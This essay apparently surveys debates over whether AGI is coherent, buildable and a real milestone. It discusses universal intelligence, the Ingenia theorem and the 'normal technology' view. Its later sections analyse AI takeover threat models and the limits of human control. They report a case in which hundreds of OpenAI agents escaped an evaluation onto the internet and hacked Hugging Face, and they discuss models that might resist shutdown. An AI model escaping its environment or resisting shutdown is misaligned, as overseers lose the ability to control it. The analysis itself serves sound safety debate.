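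A learner that favours simple patterns might therefore do well in many unrelated fields. To test this, Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, rearranged them as images, and gave them to neural networks designed for computer vision. The networks learned from the tables even though the data had no spatial structure to exploit, and the researchers proved limits on how badly the networks would do on new data. They also found that language models are more likely to generate simple number sequences than complicated ones, even before training.

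These results do not show that one network will beat every specialist. They do remove the supposed mathematical reason for thinking that each field needs its own learner. (The belief that the world will stay orderly is itself a guess from past experience, as philosophers since David Hume have pointed out, but critics of AGI rely on it as much as anyone.)

Goldfeder and colleagues have a second argument, which does not require weighting all tasks equally. A system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks should beat it. Their main example is AlphaFold, which made dramatic gains in predicting protein structure because its developers designed and trained it to do that. They doubt that an AI that folds both proteins and laundry would match a specialist at either.

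This argument is better, but it treats skills as if they compete for a fixed supply of energy. Learning one skill can help with others, as algebra does with physics and accounting. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have something in common, but point out that it can also worsen performance, which researchers call negative transfer. Which effect is larger depends on the tasks, and only experiments can settle it. The history Goldblum and colleagues describe favours breadth, since one kind of network, the transformer, now does many jobs that once needed purpose-built systems. Broad systems may also outperform people even if they remain worse than specialised systems at particular tasks.

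### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to define competence at all possible tasks without weighting them equally. Their formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ_{μ∈E} 2^{−K(μ)} · V_μ^π

- π is the agent, which can be anything that receives information and acts.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. A game of chess is one example.
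- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate, provided that the total reward is limited.
- V_μ^π is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, measured in bits.
- 2^{−K(μ)} is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Υ(π), the sum of all these weighted rewards, is the agent's universal intelligence.

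The weights follow Occam's razor, the principle that a simpler explanation is more likely to be true. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its next value is 58. 10 is the correct answer on an intelligence test because it comes from the simpler rule, and Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward the same preference for simplicity.

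Under this definition Deep Blue scores very low, because it earns rewards only at chess. A crude agent that remembers which actions earned rewards and usually repeats them would score higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and chooses the action with the best expected outcome, would get the highest possible score. No computer could run AIXI or calculate K exactly. Legg and Hutter suspected that humans might not score especially high, because much of the brain handles information from the senses and is therefore "quite specialised". Legg, who gave AGI its name, thus accepted LeCun's starting point nearly two decades earlier.

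Legg and Hutter reply that the no free lunch theorem does not apply to their definition, because they do not weight all environments equally. Goldfeder and colleagues still call the definition infeasible, arguing that no finite system could be strong across everything computable. But the formula produces a score and sets no pass mark. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments at or below 100. An agent could therefore score very well while failing at nearly all possible tasks. This makes a high score easier to achieve but less informative, because complicated tasks such as chess, and presumably running a company, hardly count.

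### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter measure it on a *reference machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program. There are infinitely many such machines. Switching machines changes the complexity of any environment by at most a fixed number of bits, but even ten bits change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024. Legg and Hutter admitted that the choice could alter how agents rank, though they expected the effect to be minor for simple machines and highly intelligent agents.

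Eight years later, Hutter helped to prove that the effect can be arbitrarily large. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe an environment where an agent's first action leads either to "heaven", where the reward is 1 forever, or to "hell", where it is 0 forever. If the reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight, any agent that happens to choose heaven scores above 0.999 and any agent that chooses hell scores below 0.001, whatever else they can do.

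Leike and Hutter use this kind of construction to show that an AIXI that is perfect when measured with one machine can score close to zero when measured with another. They also show that any computable way of behaving, including doing nothing, can score close to the maximum on a suitably chosen machine. That machine gives most of the weight to an environment that seems normal as long as the agent sticks to the chosen behaviour, but sends it to hell the first time it does anything else.

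These machines are obviously rigged, so the practical question is whether sensible ones give similar results. Shane Legg and Joel Veness, in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), turned the definition into a working test by sampling random programs from a simple machine. Minor changes to the machine did not qualitatively change the results. That is encouraging, but they tried only one basic machine, a limit they acknowledged. Nobody has found a principled way to exclude the rigged ones. One might require that programs for a new machine translate easily into programs for a standard machine, but someone has to choose the standard machine, and that choice raises the same problem.

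Like Majumdar's definition, even the widest definition of generality contains a choice about which tasks count for more. This supports LeCun's position, because no neutral standard makes a system general without qualification. But it also weakens his claim that people are narrow, which likewise depends on a way of weighting tasks that no neutral standard supports.

### General or universal?

Demis Hassabis replied to LeCun on X in December 2025, calling him "just plain incorrect" and accusing him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder, Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it is learning. For him, a general system is one that could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks that human brains and today's large AI models both come close to this, and described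 them as approximate Turing machines, after Turing's idealised computer with unlimited memory. He also saw the chess example differently. Carlsen has limited memory and limited time to move, but Hassabis was impressed that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

Goldfeder and colleagues reply that they are not confusing the two ideas, because they think people have neither kind of intelligence. They doubt that the brain is close to a Turing machine. Even if it is, they argue, people have finite memory, time and attention, and can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems".

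People who claim that no system is general are right that the comparison with a Turing machine proves little. An old home computer with unlimited extra memory could run any program, but that would not make it good at learning or at discovering which program to run. What a system could do with unlimited time is also very weak evidence of what it will do this year. With pencil and paper, a person could in principle beat Magnus Carlsen by working through a chess program's calculations, but the game would take longer than a human lifetime.

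The "tiny sliver" argument is no better. Ten yes/no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to label those combinations, a number with 309 digits. Every person, chess program and future computer can handle only a minute fraction of problems on that scale. A standard that puts them all at practically zero cannot distinguish Carlsen from Deep Blue, which is the distinction most people want the word "general" to make. LeCun seems to need it too. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* reports that he has since suggested that real intelligence shows when someone solves new problems without prior training. Some systems can do that across more kinds of problem than others, and it is natural to call them more general.

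Hassabis's point about invention deserves more attention than it got. People also invented chess programs, and Carlsen can play as well as a chess program if he uses one. Whether people are bad at chess therefore depends on whether they are allowed to use their tools.

Both sides' arguments are compatible with a comparative idea like Majumdar's, in which a system is more or less general over a stated range of tasks, with stated resources. Hassabis now describes something closer to this than to "anything computable". In *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, a Chinese report on an interview he gave in October 2026, 程 (2026) writes that Hassabis wants AGI to cover the full range of human cognition and, above all, to think originally. Yet almost no human could pass his proposed test, which is to give an AI only the scientific knowledge available before 1901 and see whether it can work out what Einstein published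 in 1905.

### Which tasks matter for a threat model

None of the threat models described so far needs a system that is competent at all possible tasks, and Ngo and colleagues explicitly rule that meaning out. To take control from people, an AI has to be better than they are at enough of the tasks they use to keep control. These include noticing that a system is misbehaving, securing the computers it runs on, cutting off its access, and persuading other people to act in time. Humans do all of these tasks, so the threat doesn't depend on whether the system could also master echolocation or the 2¹⁰²⁴ labellings.

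Being superhuman at something else is not enough. Deep Blue could not have stopped anyone from switching it off.

The argument that people are specialised can even make these threat models more plausible. If people are bad at chess because their ancestors never needed it, they may be bad at finding flaws in software or checking the work of thousands of AI agents for the same reason. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that human performance is not a natural limit for machines, and the adaptable system they propose could learn to beat people at every task on which control depends.

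LeCun does not share these fears, but for a different reason. He has "zero concerns" about human extinction and says that being intelligent does not make something want to dominate, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. This claim about what AI systems will want is independent of whether intelligence is general, so someone could reject it and still agree with everything LeCun says about chess.

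The critique does count against some arguments, such as the argument that AGI would find a way around any safeguard because it is general. No finite system is that capable. Goldfeder and colleagues note that even standard planning problems can become intractable in the worst case, so an AI could not foresee every countermeasure and would have blind spots. A threat model that depends on a safeguard failing needs a specific reason why that safeguard would fail.

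Specialisation could also change where the danger comes from. If specialised systems keep outperforming general ones, developers may rely on systems that predict protein structures very well but cannot deceive anyone. Scenarios that begin with one network learning everything would then become less likely. But Goldfeder and colleagues also suggest combining specialists into larger systems where necessary, and a broad system could use a specialist as a tool. Developers would have to test the combined system on the tasks by which people keep control, because testing each part alone could miss what the parts can do together.

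## The claim that AGI cannot be built

Someone can accept that AGI is a clear enough idea, and that people are general in the ordinary sense, and still believe that no machine will ever match them. Critics defend three versions of this belief, from strongest to weakest. Some hold that AGI is impossible in principle, so no computer of any size or design could qualify. Others hold that it is impossible in feasible time, because finding the right program would take astronomically long even if one exists. The most cautious critics claim only that present methods will not lead to AGI.

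*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) translates popular arguments against language models into the terms of computer science and finds that many are weaker than they sound. LeCun, for instance, argues that human-level language requires an internal model of the world and that language models lack one. A large enough neural network can represent a very wide range of mechanisms, so his argument depends on whether a network can learn a world model from text. Better data or training might overturn a claim like this, but they could not overturn a proof that no computer can produce human-level language.

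### An engineer with every advantage

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most precise argument about whether AGI can be built in a feasible amount of time, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that human thought is a form of computation, so they do not deny that a program could think as people do. But they claim to have proved that nobody can find such a program by machine learning in a realistic amount of time.

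Computer scientists call a problem *tractable* if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, n. When n is 100, n² is 10,000, but 2ⁿ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰, so a method that needs 2ⁿ steps quickly becomes impractical as n grows.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many examples of human behaviour as she likes. Each example pairs a situation, s, with something a person might do in it, b. The examples contain no errors. Ingenia may use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet, as long as the finished program fits into her computer's memory. She also knows that a suitable program exists. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A that satisfies:

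Pr_{s∼D_n}[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

- D is the distribution that the examples come from, and n is the length of the longest description of a situation.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains the ones a person might show in situation s.
- |B_s|/|B| is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random.
- ε(n) is the margin by which the program has to beat chance. It can be tiny, provided that it does not shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

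If each situation allows 1,000 possible behaviours and 50 of them are human-like, random guessing succeeds 5% of the time, and Ingenia needs a program that does only slightly better. Her method for finding one needs only a non-negligible chance of success. Van Rooij and colleagues make the task this easy on purpose. They reason that if Ingenia cannot do it, real engineers, who have messy data and higher standards to meet, cannot do it either.

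### The reduction from a hard problem

The proof is a *reduction*, which shows that anyone who could solve one problem could also solve another that is already known to be intractable. The intractable problem here is called Perfect-vs-Chance. A source produces pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. Either some short, efficient program predicts y from x perfectly, or no short program predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to decide which of these is true. It looks easy, since the two cases are so different, but Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is intractable. (Like most results of this kind, the proof relies on conjectures that nearly all computer scientists believe and nobody has proved, such as P ≠ NP.)

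The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that Ingenia has an efficient learning method, M, that solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any source of pairs from Perfect-vs-Chance and give them to M as if each x were a situation and each y a behaviour. There are two possible behaviours, so chance is 50%.
3. M returns a program. Test it on fresh pairs, repeat the process many times, and keep the best program.
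4. If the best program clearly beats 50%, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.
5. This answer is almost always right. If a perfect program exists, M will find something better than chance in at least some of its attempts. If none exists, M has nothing to find.
6. M would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which is impossible. So M does not exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues draw sweeping conclusions from this result, which they call the Ingenia Theorem. They describe any AI that companies build in the next few decades as a "decoy", which may seem human in casual tests but will differ from people in exponentially many situations. They say the same of systems meant to reproduce a single open-ended ability, such as reasoning, language or problem-solving. They also argue that building a mind piece by piece would not help, because if engineers could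 efficiently build the parts and put them together, they could efficiently build the whole.

### What the proof assumes about human behaviour

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the error is in the second step. Ingenia needs a method that can learn human behaviour, but the pairs in Perfect-vs-Chance may be unrelated to it, so a method could learn human behaviour and still fail on those pairs. The symbol D means human behaviour in the description of the task, but in the proof it means any distribution that a computer can efficiently sample.

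The appendix to the proof avoids the gap by requiring M to work "regardless of the distribution". The reduction is then valid, but it shows only that no efficient method can learn every pattern that an efficient program can produce. Computer scientists have known this since the 1980s, and like the no free lunch theorem, it implies little about any particular kind of data. Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. People's chess moves follow the rules of the game, for example, and the images they see have a layered structure that a learner can exploit.

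Guerzhoy also shows that the same reasoning would lead to false conclusions about other tasks. The proof's mathematics isn't specific to people, so one can replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a large collection that researchers use to train image recognition. The proof would then show that learning to label these photographs is intractable, but neural networks learned to do it in 2012. Guerzhoy adds the task of telling whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale, since a defender might reply that the networks somehow solved an intractable problem. The proof would imply that this plainly tractable task is intractable too.

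Defenders could try to repair the argument by showing that human behaviour is almost arbitrary. A person with pen and paper can in principle carry out any algorithm, including ones whose results no efficient learner could predict. Guerzhoy answers that people write down their intermediate steps, and that examples that include these steps may be much easier to learn from. If the examples leave out essential information, such as the secret random key someone uses to encrypt a message, neither people nor machines can learn to predict the result, so failing to predict it does not show a lack of intelligence. A successful repair would need a mathematical description of human behaviour and a proof that its unlearnable parts matter, and nobody has supplied either.

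This objection defeats the theorem as an argument about AGI. It does not show that human behaviour is easy to learn, and Guerzhoy does not claim that it does.

Even a repaired theorem would not settle whether AGI is feasible in practice. As *10 quick takes about AGI* points out, complexity theory mainly describes how the computation needed for a fully general solution increases as problems grow without limit. The situations people face are limited in size. Van Rooij and colleagues assert that situations of human complexity are already large enough to require an astronomical amount of computation, but their theorem contains no figure that would establish this.

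Evolution is also a problem for the claim that minds are intractable to produce, because it is a physical process that produced people. As Guerzhoy argues in the later paper, if no physical process can do this efficiently, then either P = NP, and many problems that look intractable are not, or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. Evolution counts less against the Ingenia Theorem itself, because it did not learn from recordings of human behaviour, but it does count against the broader conclusion that engineers cannot succeed by any route.

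### Arguments that AGI is impossible in principle

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith have argued for years that AGI is mathematically impossible. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) restates their case and answers its critics. They argue that a computer can only run mathematical models, while human intelligence comes from a *complex system*, a body that keeps changing as it exchanges energy and information with a changing natural and social world. Mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes. They conclude that no program can reproduce what people do, least of all in open-ended conversation or in situations nobody has met before.

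Their more technical reason is that complex systems are not *ergodic*. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average across many players grows by 5% a round. But a player who starts with $100, wins once and loses once has $90 left, and almost everyone who keeps playing eventually goes broke. Machine learning assumes that future data will come from the same distribution as the training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that when the underlying process is not ergodic, good results in training don't guarantee good performance later.

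However, the lack of a guarantee does not prove that failure is certain. People also have to learn from a past that differs from the future, and they often cope. The gamble is also non-ergodic, yet anyone can model it exactly. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that real complex systems are much harder to model than their example, so non-ergodicity alone is not enough to support their argument.

A common objection is that the brain is a physical system and that a computer can in principle simulate any finite physical system, an idea known as the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. Landgrebe and Smith, who are materialists, reply that the principle is a conjecture and that using it would require knowing the equations and starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and their surroundings. They also say that even an exact simulation of a brain would follow only one path through an open environment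 and could not predict that environment.

This last reply concedes too much. Every person's life is also a single path through an unpredictable world, and a perfect simulation of someone's brain would be as intelligent as that person. The practical point about particles is convincing, but it shows only that nobody can copy a brain in full physical detail. Most definitions of AGI require a machine to match what people can do, not how their brains do it. The argument therefore depends on the premise that matching human performance requires an adequate model of the whole human system, and Landgrebe and Smith do not establish that premise.

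Ragnar Fjelland's *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* (2020) emphasises the body instead. Fjelland follows the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that much of what people know is tacit. They acquire it by growing up in a culture and acting in the world, and cannot write it all down. Computers have no childhood and no life among other people. The argument assumes that nothing else, such as millions of hours of video or practice in simulated worlds, can replace a human life. That assumption is more plausible for comforting a patient than for writing software. The argument also leaves open whether a robot that lived among people for years could acquire the missing knowledge.

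Another argument relies on well-known limits on computation. In *The Infinite Choice Barrier*, M. M. Schlereth argues that no algorithm can be generally intelligent. *AGI Is Mathematically Impossible (3)*, a summary by ICBTheory, lists three barriers: some questions have no algorithm that answers them, signals break down when there is too much disorder, and most real-world problems are "fundamentally incompressible", with no description much shorter than the problem itself. Goldblum and colleagues found that real datasets compress a great deal, which conflicts with the third barrier. All three barriers would also prevent people from being generally intelligent, unless human thought does something that no algorithm can. The physicist Roger Penrose has used Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue that it does, but nobody has shown that this is true.

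Majumdar also proves an impossibility result, but it concerns recognising AGI, not building it. By Rice's theorem, no program can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Majumdar applies this theorem to the property of being AGI. This requires assuming that at least one agent is AGI and at least one is not, so the proof cannot show that AGI does not exist.

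The result is narrower than it looks, even as a limit on recognizing AGI. Rice's theorem covers programs that may run forever, whereas Majumdar's agents have to stay within a fixed budget. If the list of tasks is finite, a tester with enough time could run an agent on all of them. Majumdar concludes that a system cannot improve itself through a process that requires certifying its successors as AGI. That may be true, but a system could also test each new version on a sample of tasks and keep the better one, much as human developers do. The theorem also shouldn't reassure people who worry about AI, because where it applies, it rules out a universal test for whether a program is safe.

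### Present methods and the results of 2026

Many researchers have supported the cautious version of the claim. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics, as part of a report on the future of AI research. 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Some critics go further. Bui (2025) argues in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* that current kinds of neural network cannot produce AGI at any scale, on the premise that real understanding requires a system that can reorganise its own structure.

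AI systems have since done mathematics that a pessimist might have thought was beyond them. In May 2026, according to The Decoder, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. The theorem implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximations is intractable. AI has thus proved an intractability result, the same general kind of result that van Rooij and colleagues used to argue against AGI. In November, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime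 numbers open since 1859.

Models improved just as quickly on unfamiliar puzzles. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments, while the best models scored below 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% with the standard set-up and 100% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models.

These results refute the idea that computers can only repeat or rearrange what people have already worked out. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything", and some modern critics have said much the same of language models. The results also undermine pessimism about automated mathematics. *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)* treats settling open questions as inherently hard to automate. This is true in general, because no program can decide every mathematical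 statement. But that limit doesn't establish which particular problems are out of reach, and three famous ones turned out to be within reach.

Landgrebe and Smith usually reply to such evidence that AI test scores are unreliable. They note that OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, in February 2026. An audit of 138 problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed to solve found serious flaws in 59.4%, and several companies' models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. On SWE-bench Pro, a newer test that includes private code, leading models at first scored about 23%, compared with over 70% on the old one. Landgrebe and Smith concede that the newer problems are also harder, and that some of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, which would have made the models look worse than they were. Memorisation also cannot explain a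 proof of an open conjecture, because there was no existing proof to memorise.

AI success at mathematics and computer games does not refute Landgrebe and Smith's main thesis. Those domains have explicit rules, and Landgrebe and Smith have always distinguished systems that explicit equations can capture from complex ones like human society. It does not refute Fjelland's argument either, because a proof requires neither a body nor an upbringing. Bui's argument is hard to test because it concerns how a system is organised and whether it truly understands, and a machine could keep proving theorems without meeting that standard.

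Van Rooij and colleagues are in a more awkward position. Their theorem is about imitating people, so no achievement in mathematics could contradict it, but they also said that AI systems would be mere decoys even for a single ability like reasoning or problem-solving. They can still maintain that OpenAI's models do not reason as people do, though that claim does not limit which problems the models can solve.

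The results don't prove the AAAI respondents wrong either. People still disagree about whether any existing system is AGI, and it is unclear whether the models of late 2026 are scaled-up versions of the approaches of 2025 or something new. Most respondents also said only that success was unlikely, which is a much weaker claim than that it was impossible. But those who doubted AI's ability to do original mathematics or solve unfamiliar puzzles now have a good reason to reconsider.

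### Copying people and outdoing them

Even if one of these arguments succeeds and no machine can ever reproduce the whole of human cognition, a machine might still be able to make a plan, deceive a developer or break into a computer. Each of these takes only some human abilities, and a machine can lack most human abilities while surpassing people at others, as Deep Blue did at chess.

The Ingenia Theorem cannot close this gap, because its formula measures resemblance to people. If a chess program finds a winning move that no person would consider, the formula counts the move as an error, because it is not in B_s, the set of things that people might do in that position. A system could fail Ingenia's test in countless situations because it was better than people in them.

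Landgrebe and Smith's argument would weaken some threat models if it were sound. Gubrud's arms race requires machines that can replace people in every phase of industry and war. The takeover that Ngo and colleagues describe ends with AI systems outmanoeuvring organised human opponents, which probably involves persuading people and reacting to unforeseen events. If machines can never handle open-ended conversation or new situations well, they would struggle with both, unless people had already given them a great deal of power. The argument does much less to weaken threat models about hacking, because software follows explicit rules, and Landgrebe and Smith themselves call language models "very effective" at programming when people carefully review their work.

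The claim that AI systems are decoys may even be a reason for concern. Suppose a company trains a system on examples of how decent people behave. If van Rooij and colleagues are right, the system will seem decent in ordinary tests but behave differently from a decent person in a vast number of untested situations. Many people who worry about misaligned AI fear this kind of failure.

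## The claim that AGI is not a milestone

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in May 2025 that even if someone builds AGI, its arrival might not change much. OpenAI had released a model called o3, which several commentators called a kind of AGI and others saw as only a modest improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this disagreement was revealing, because an event as momentous as AGI is supposed to be should be obvious. They concluded that businesses, governments and safety researchers have no reason to act differently when a company announces AGI.

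The argument builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, a longer essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute the previous month. Narayanan and Kapoor also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean trivial. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species. They expect it to transform the economy as thoroughly as the Industrial Revolution did, but over decades and in ways that depend on the decisions people make during that time.

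### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AGI would lack the two properties that made the atomic bomb a real milestone. The bomb was observable, because nobody could mistake a nuclear explosion for anything else. It also had immediate effects, since its use helped to end the Second World War quickly and then reshaped world politics.

The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because the bomb also had to be used before it had much effect on the war. The first nuclear explosion was a test in New Mexico in July 1945, and the United States bombed Hiroshima three weeks later. The wait was short because a government at war had already prepared to use the bomb. How soon a technology matters therefore depends partly on how badly someone wants to use it, so the average delay for past inventions may be a poor guide to a particular case.

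### Why nobody would recognise it

To show that AGI is not observable, Narayanan and Kapoor sort its definitions by what they measure: a system's impact on the world, its internal workings, or its behaviour in tests.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by its impact on work. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a system that met this definition would matter enormously. But whether an AI can do someone's job depends on its circumstances as well as its abilities. For example, an AI could not fully replace a medical researcher unless society let it run large experiments on people, which they think society should not and will not do. No laboratory test could establish that a system meets this definition, so they conclude that people could recognise AGI only in retrospect.

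Some definitions of AGI are based on a system's internal workings, such as whether it understands cause and effect, or reasons and learns as people do. Researchers struggle to observe these directly, so they test behaviour instead, and engineers then build systems that pass the tests without the expected inner workings. Such a definition can also be too strict, because an AI might transform whole industries while lacking a toddler's understanding of some parts of the world.

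Most definitions of AGI rely on behaviour, usually scores on standard tests. The forecasting site Metaculus has a question about when machines will match people, judged by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. This standard is too weak, because developers can improve a system's exam results without making it much more useful at work.

The objection to impact-based definitions is the most original of these, but it proves less than Narayanan and Kapoor claim. Regulators approve a drug after trials on a few thousand patients, long before most people who need it have taken it. Researchers could likewise give an AI system an accountant's permissions at fifty firms for a year and compare its work with that of human accountants. The trial would miss some problems, and its results would come a year after the system's release. That delay supports the view that nobody can recognise AGI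 on the day it is released, but not the view that everyone must wait until AI has spread through the whole economy.

### Diffusion and its exceptions

The case against immediate effects depends on *diffusion*, the spread of a technology through the economy. Companies have to build useful products around an AI model, train their staff and reorganise work, and governments may have to change laws. Electricity and computing took decades to spread this way. Growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3% a year and was extraordinary because it continued for so long.

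Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference, reports his team's tests of models that three leading companies had released over roughly two years. Capability rose dramatically, but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. On standard tests, an agent that succeeds every time at 70% of its tasks gets the same score as one that fails unpredictably at any task 30% of the time. A company could hand over the 70% of tasks that the first agent always completes and keep the rest, but the second agent is almost useless without supervision.

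He also uses software engineering as a case study, because programmers adopted AI agents especially quickly. Writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of the job to begin with. Engineers also have to work out what customers need and understand the finished program well enough to take responsibility for it. AI has not reduced that work and may have added to it.

This is good evidence that a better model does not immediately replace workers. It is less certain that the delay will last. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan argues that AI systems will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks in real organisations, and that this limits how fast they can spread. Ajeya Cotra, who debates him there, asks whether more capable systems could carry over what they learn from areas where data is easy to collect. If they can, greater capability would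 itself speed up diffusion. Electric motors could not carry over learning in this way, so the history of electricity can't show whether the delay will last for AI.

Some harms do not depend on diffusion through organisations. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), their reply to the journalist Derek Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Thompson agreed with them that AI is changing employment slowly, but thought that its dangers in areas such as cybersecurity and biology called for extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that their case about misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society prepares. They say it never depended on slow adoption, since an attacker can cause harm without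 reorganising a company.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is software that finds security flaws automatically. These tools have worked at a superhuman scale for years, and anyone can download them, yet they became mainly defensive because defenders had better access to the systems they were testing. During the transition, early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and for a while 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI-assisted attacks to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk, and they want governments to invest in defending them.

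### From capability to power

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about diffusion concerns economics. They respond to the fear that people will lose control of AI by distinguishing capability from power. They say Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, mixes the two in his definition of "powerful AI". He lists abilities, such as proving unsolved theorems and writing good novels, alongside things an AI can do only if people let it, such as ordering materials and directing experiments.

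Their inference has five steps:

1. Capability belongs to an AI system, but power depends on the environment where people put it.
2. People design that environment.
3. People can therefore decide how much power a system gets, however capable it is.
4. A system cannot escape human control without enough power.
5. So there is no level of capability at which human control becomes infeasible.

They also predict that people will mostly choose well. Businesses have strong reasons not to use AI without adequate oversight, as companies found with self-driving cars, and regulation can strengthen those reasons where necessary.

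The first step is right about the power that people grant, as Ngo's example of the lone server shows. But some capabilities are ways of gaining power, such as finding flaws in software or persuading someone to hand over a password. How well restrictions on an AI's access work therefore depends on the AI's capabilities as well as on the restrictions.

This creates a problem for the second and third steps, because a system may not stay in the environment that people designed for it. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) discusses a case in which hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked the company Hugging Face. Better barriers might have stopped them, and the incident did not end human control of anything important. Still, people can decide how much power a system gets only if they can enforce the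 decision, and enforcement becomes harder as the system gets better at evading it. The third step therefore needs a further premise, that safeguards will keep pace with capability. That may be true, but it does not follow from the distinction between capability and power.

The people who could withhold power from AI systems are also spread across many companies and countries. Narayanan and Kapoor say that no country will keep a long lead in AI because capabilities spread between countries within months. If so, one careful company can't decide how much power AI systems will have, because a less careful one will soon have a similar model. Their answer is resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm from any source. This is sensible, but it replaces the claim that people can withhold power with the claim that they can cope when somebody doesn't withhold it.

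The fourth step is close to a definition, and few people would dispute it. It is consistent with a threat model in which AI systems acquire enough power, either by taking it or because people keep giving them more.

In the conclusion, "infeasible" can mean that people could not keep control whatever they did, or that they are very unlikely to keep it. A company could leave its best model disconnected from everything, but most accounts of AI catastrophe predict that companies won't, because a disconnected model earns very little.

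### What companies are choosing

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of restraint from businesses, but Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned a revised version to guide development from 2027.

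The code supports their argument less than it first appears to, because it mostly concerns how models should behave. A model that accepts shutdown because its developers trained it to is well aligned, but a misaligned model might not accept it. The capability and power argument needs limits that work even when training has failed. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, came closer to proposing such limits. The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (October 2026) reports his view that companies should treat an advanced model like a powerful employee who might make mistakes or be compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task.

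OpenAI sells personal agents called Dots, which can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, through accounts the user connects. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (December 2026) reports that on December 2 the company opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, less than three months after launching them for customers on more expensive plans. Meta has a competing agent, Muse. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026).

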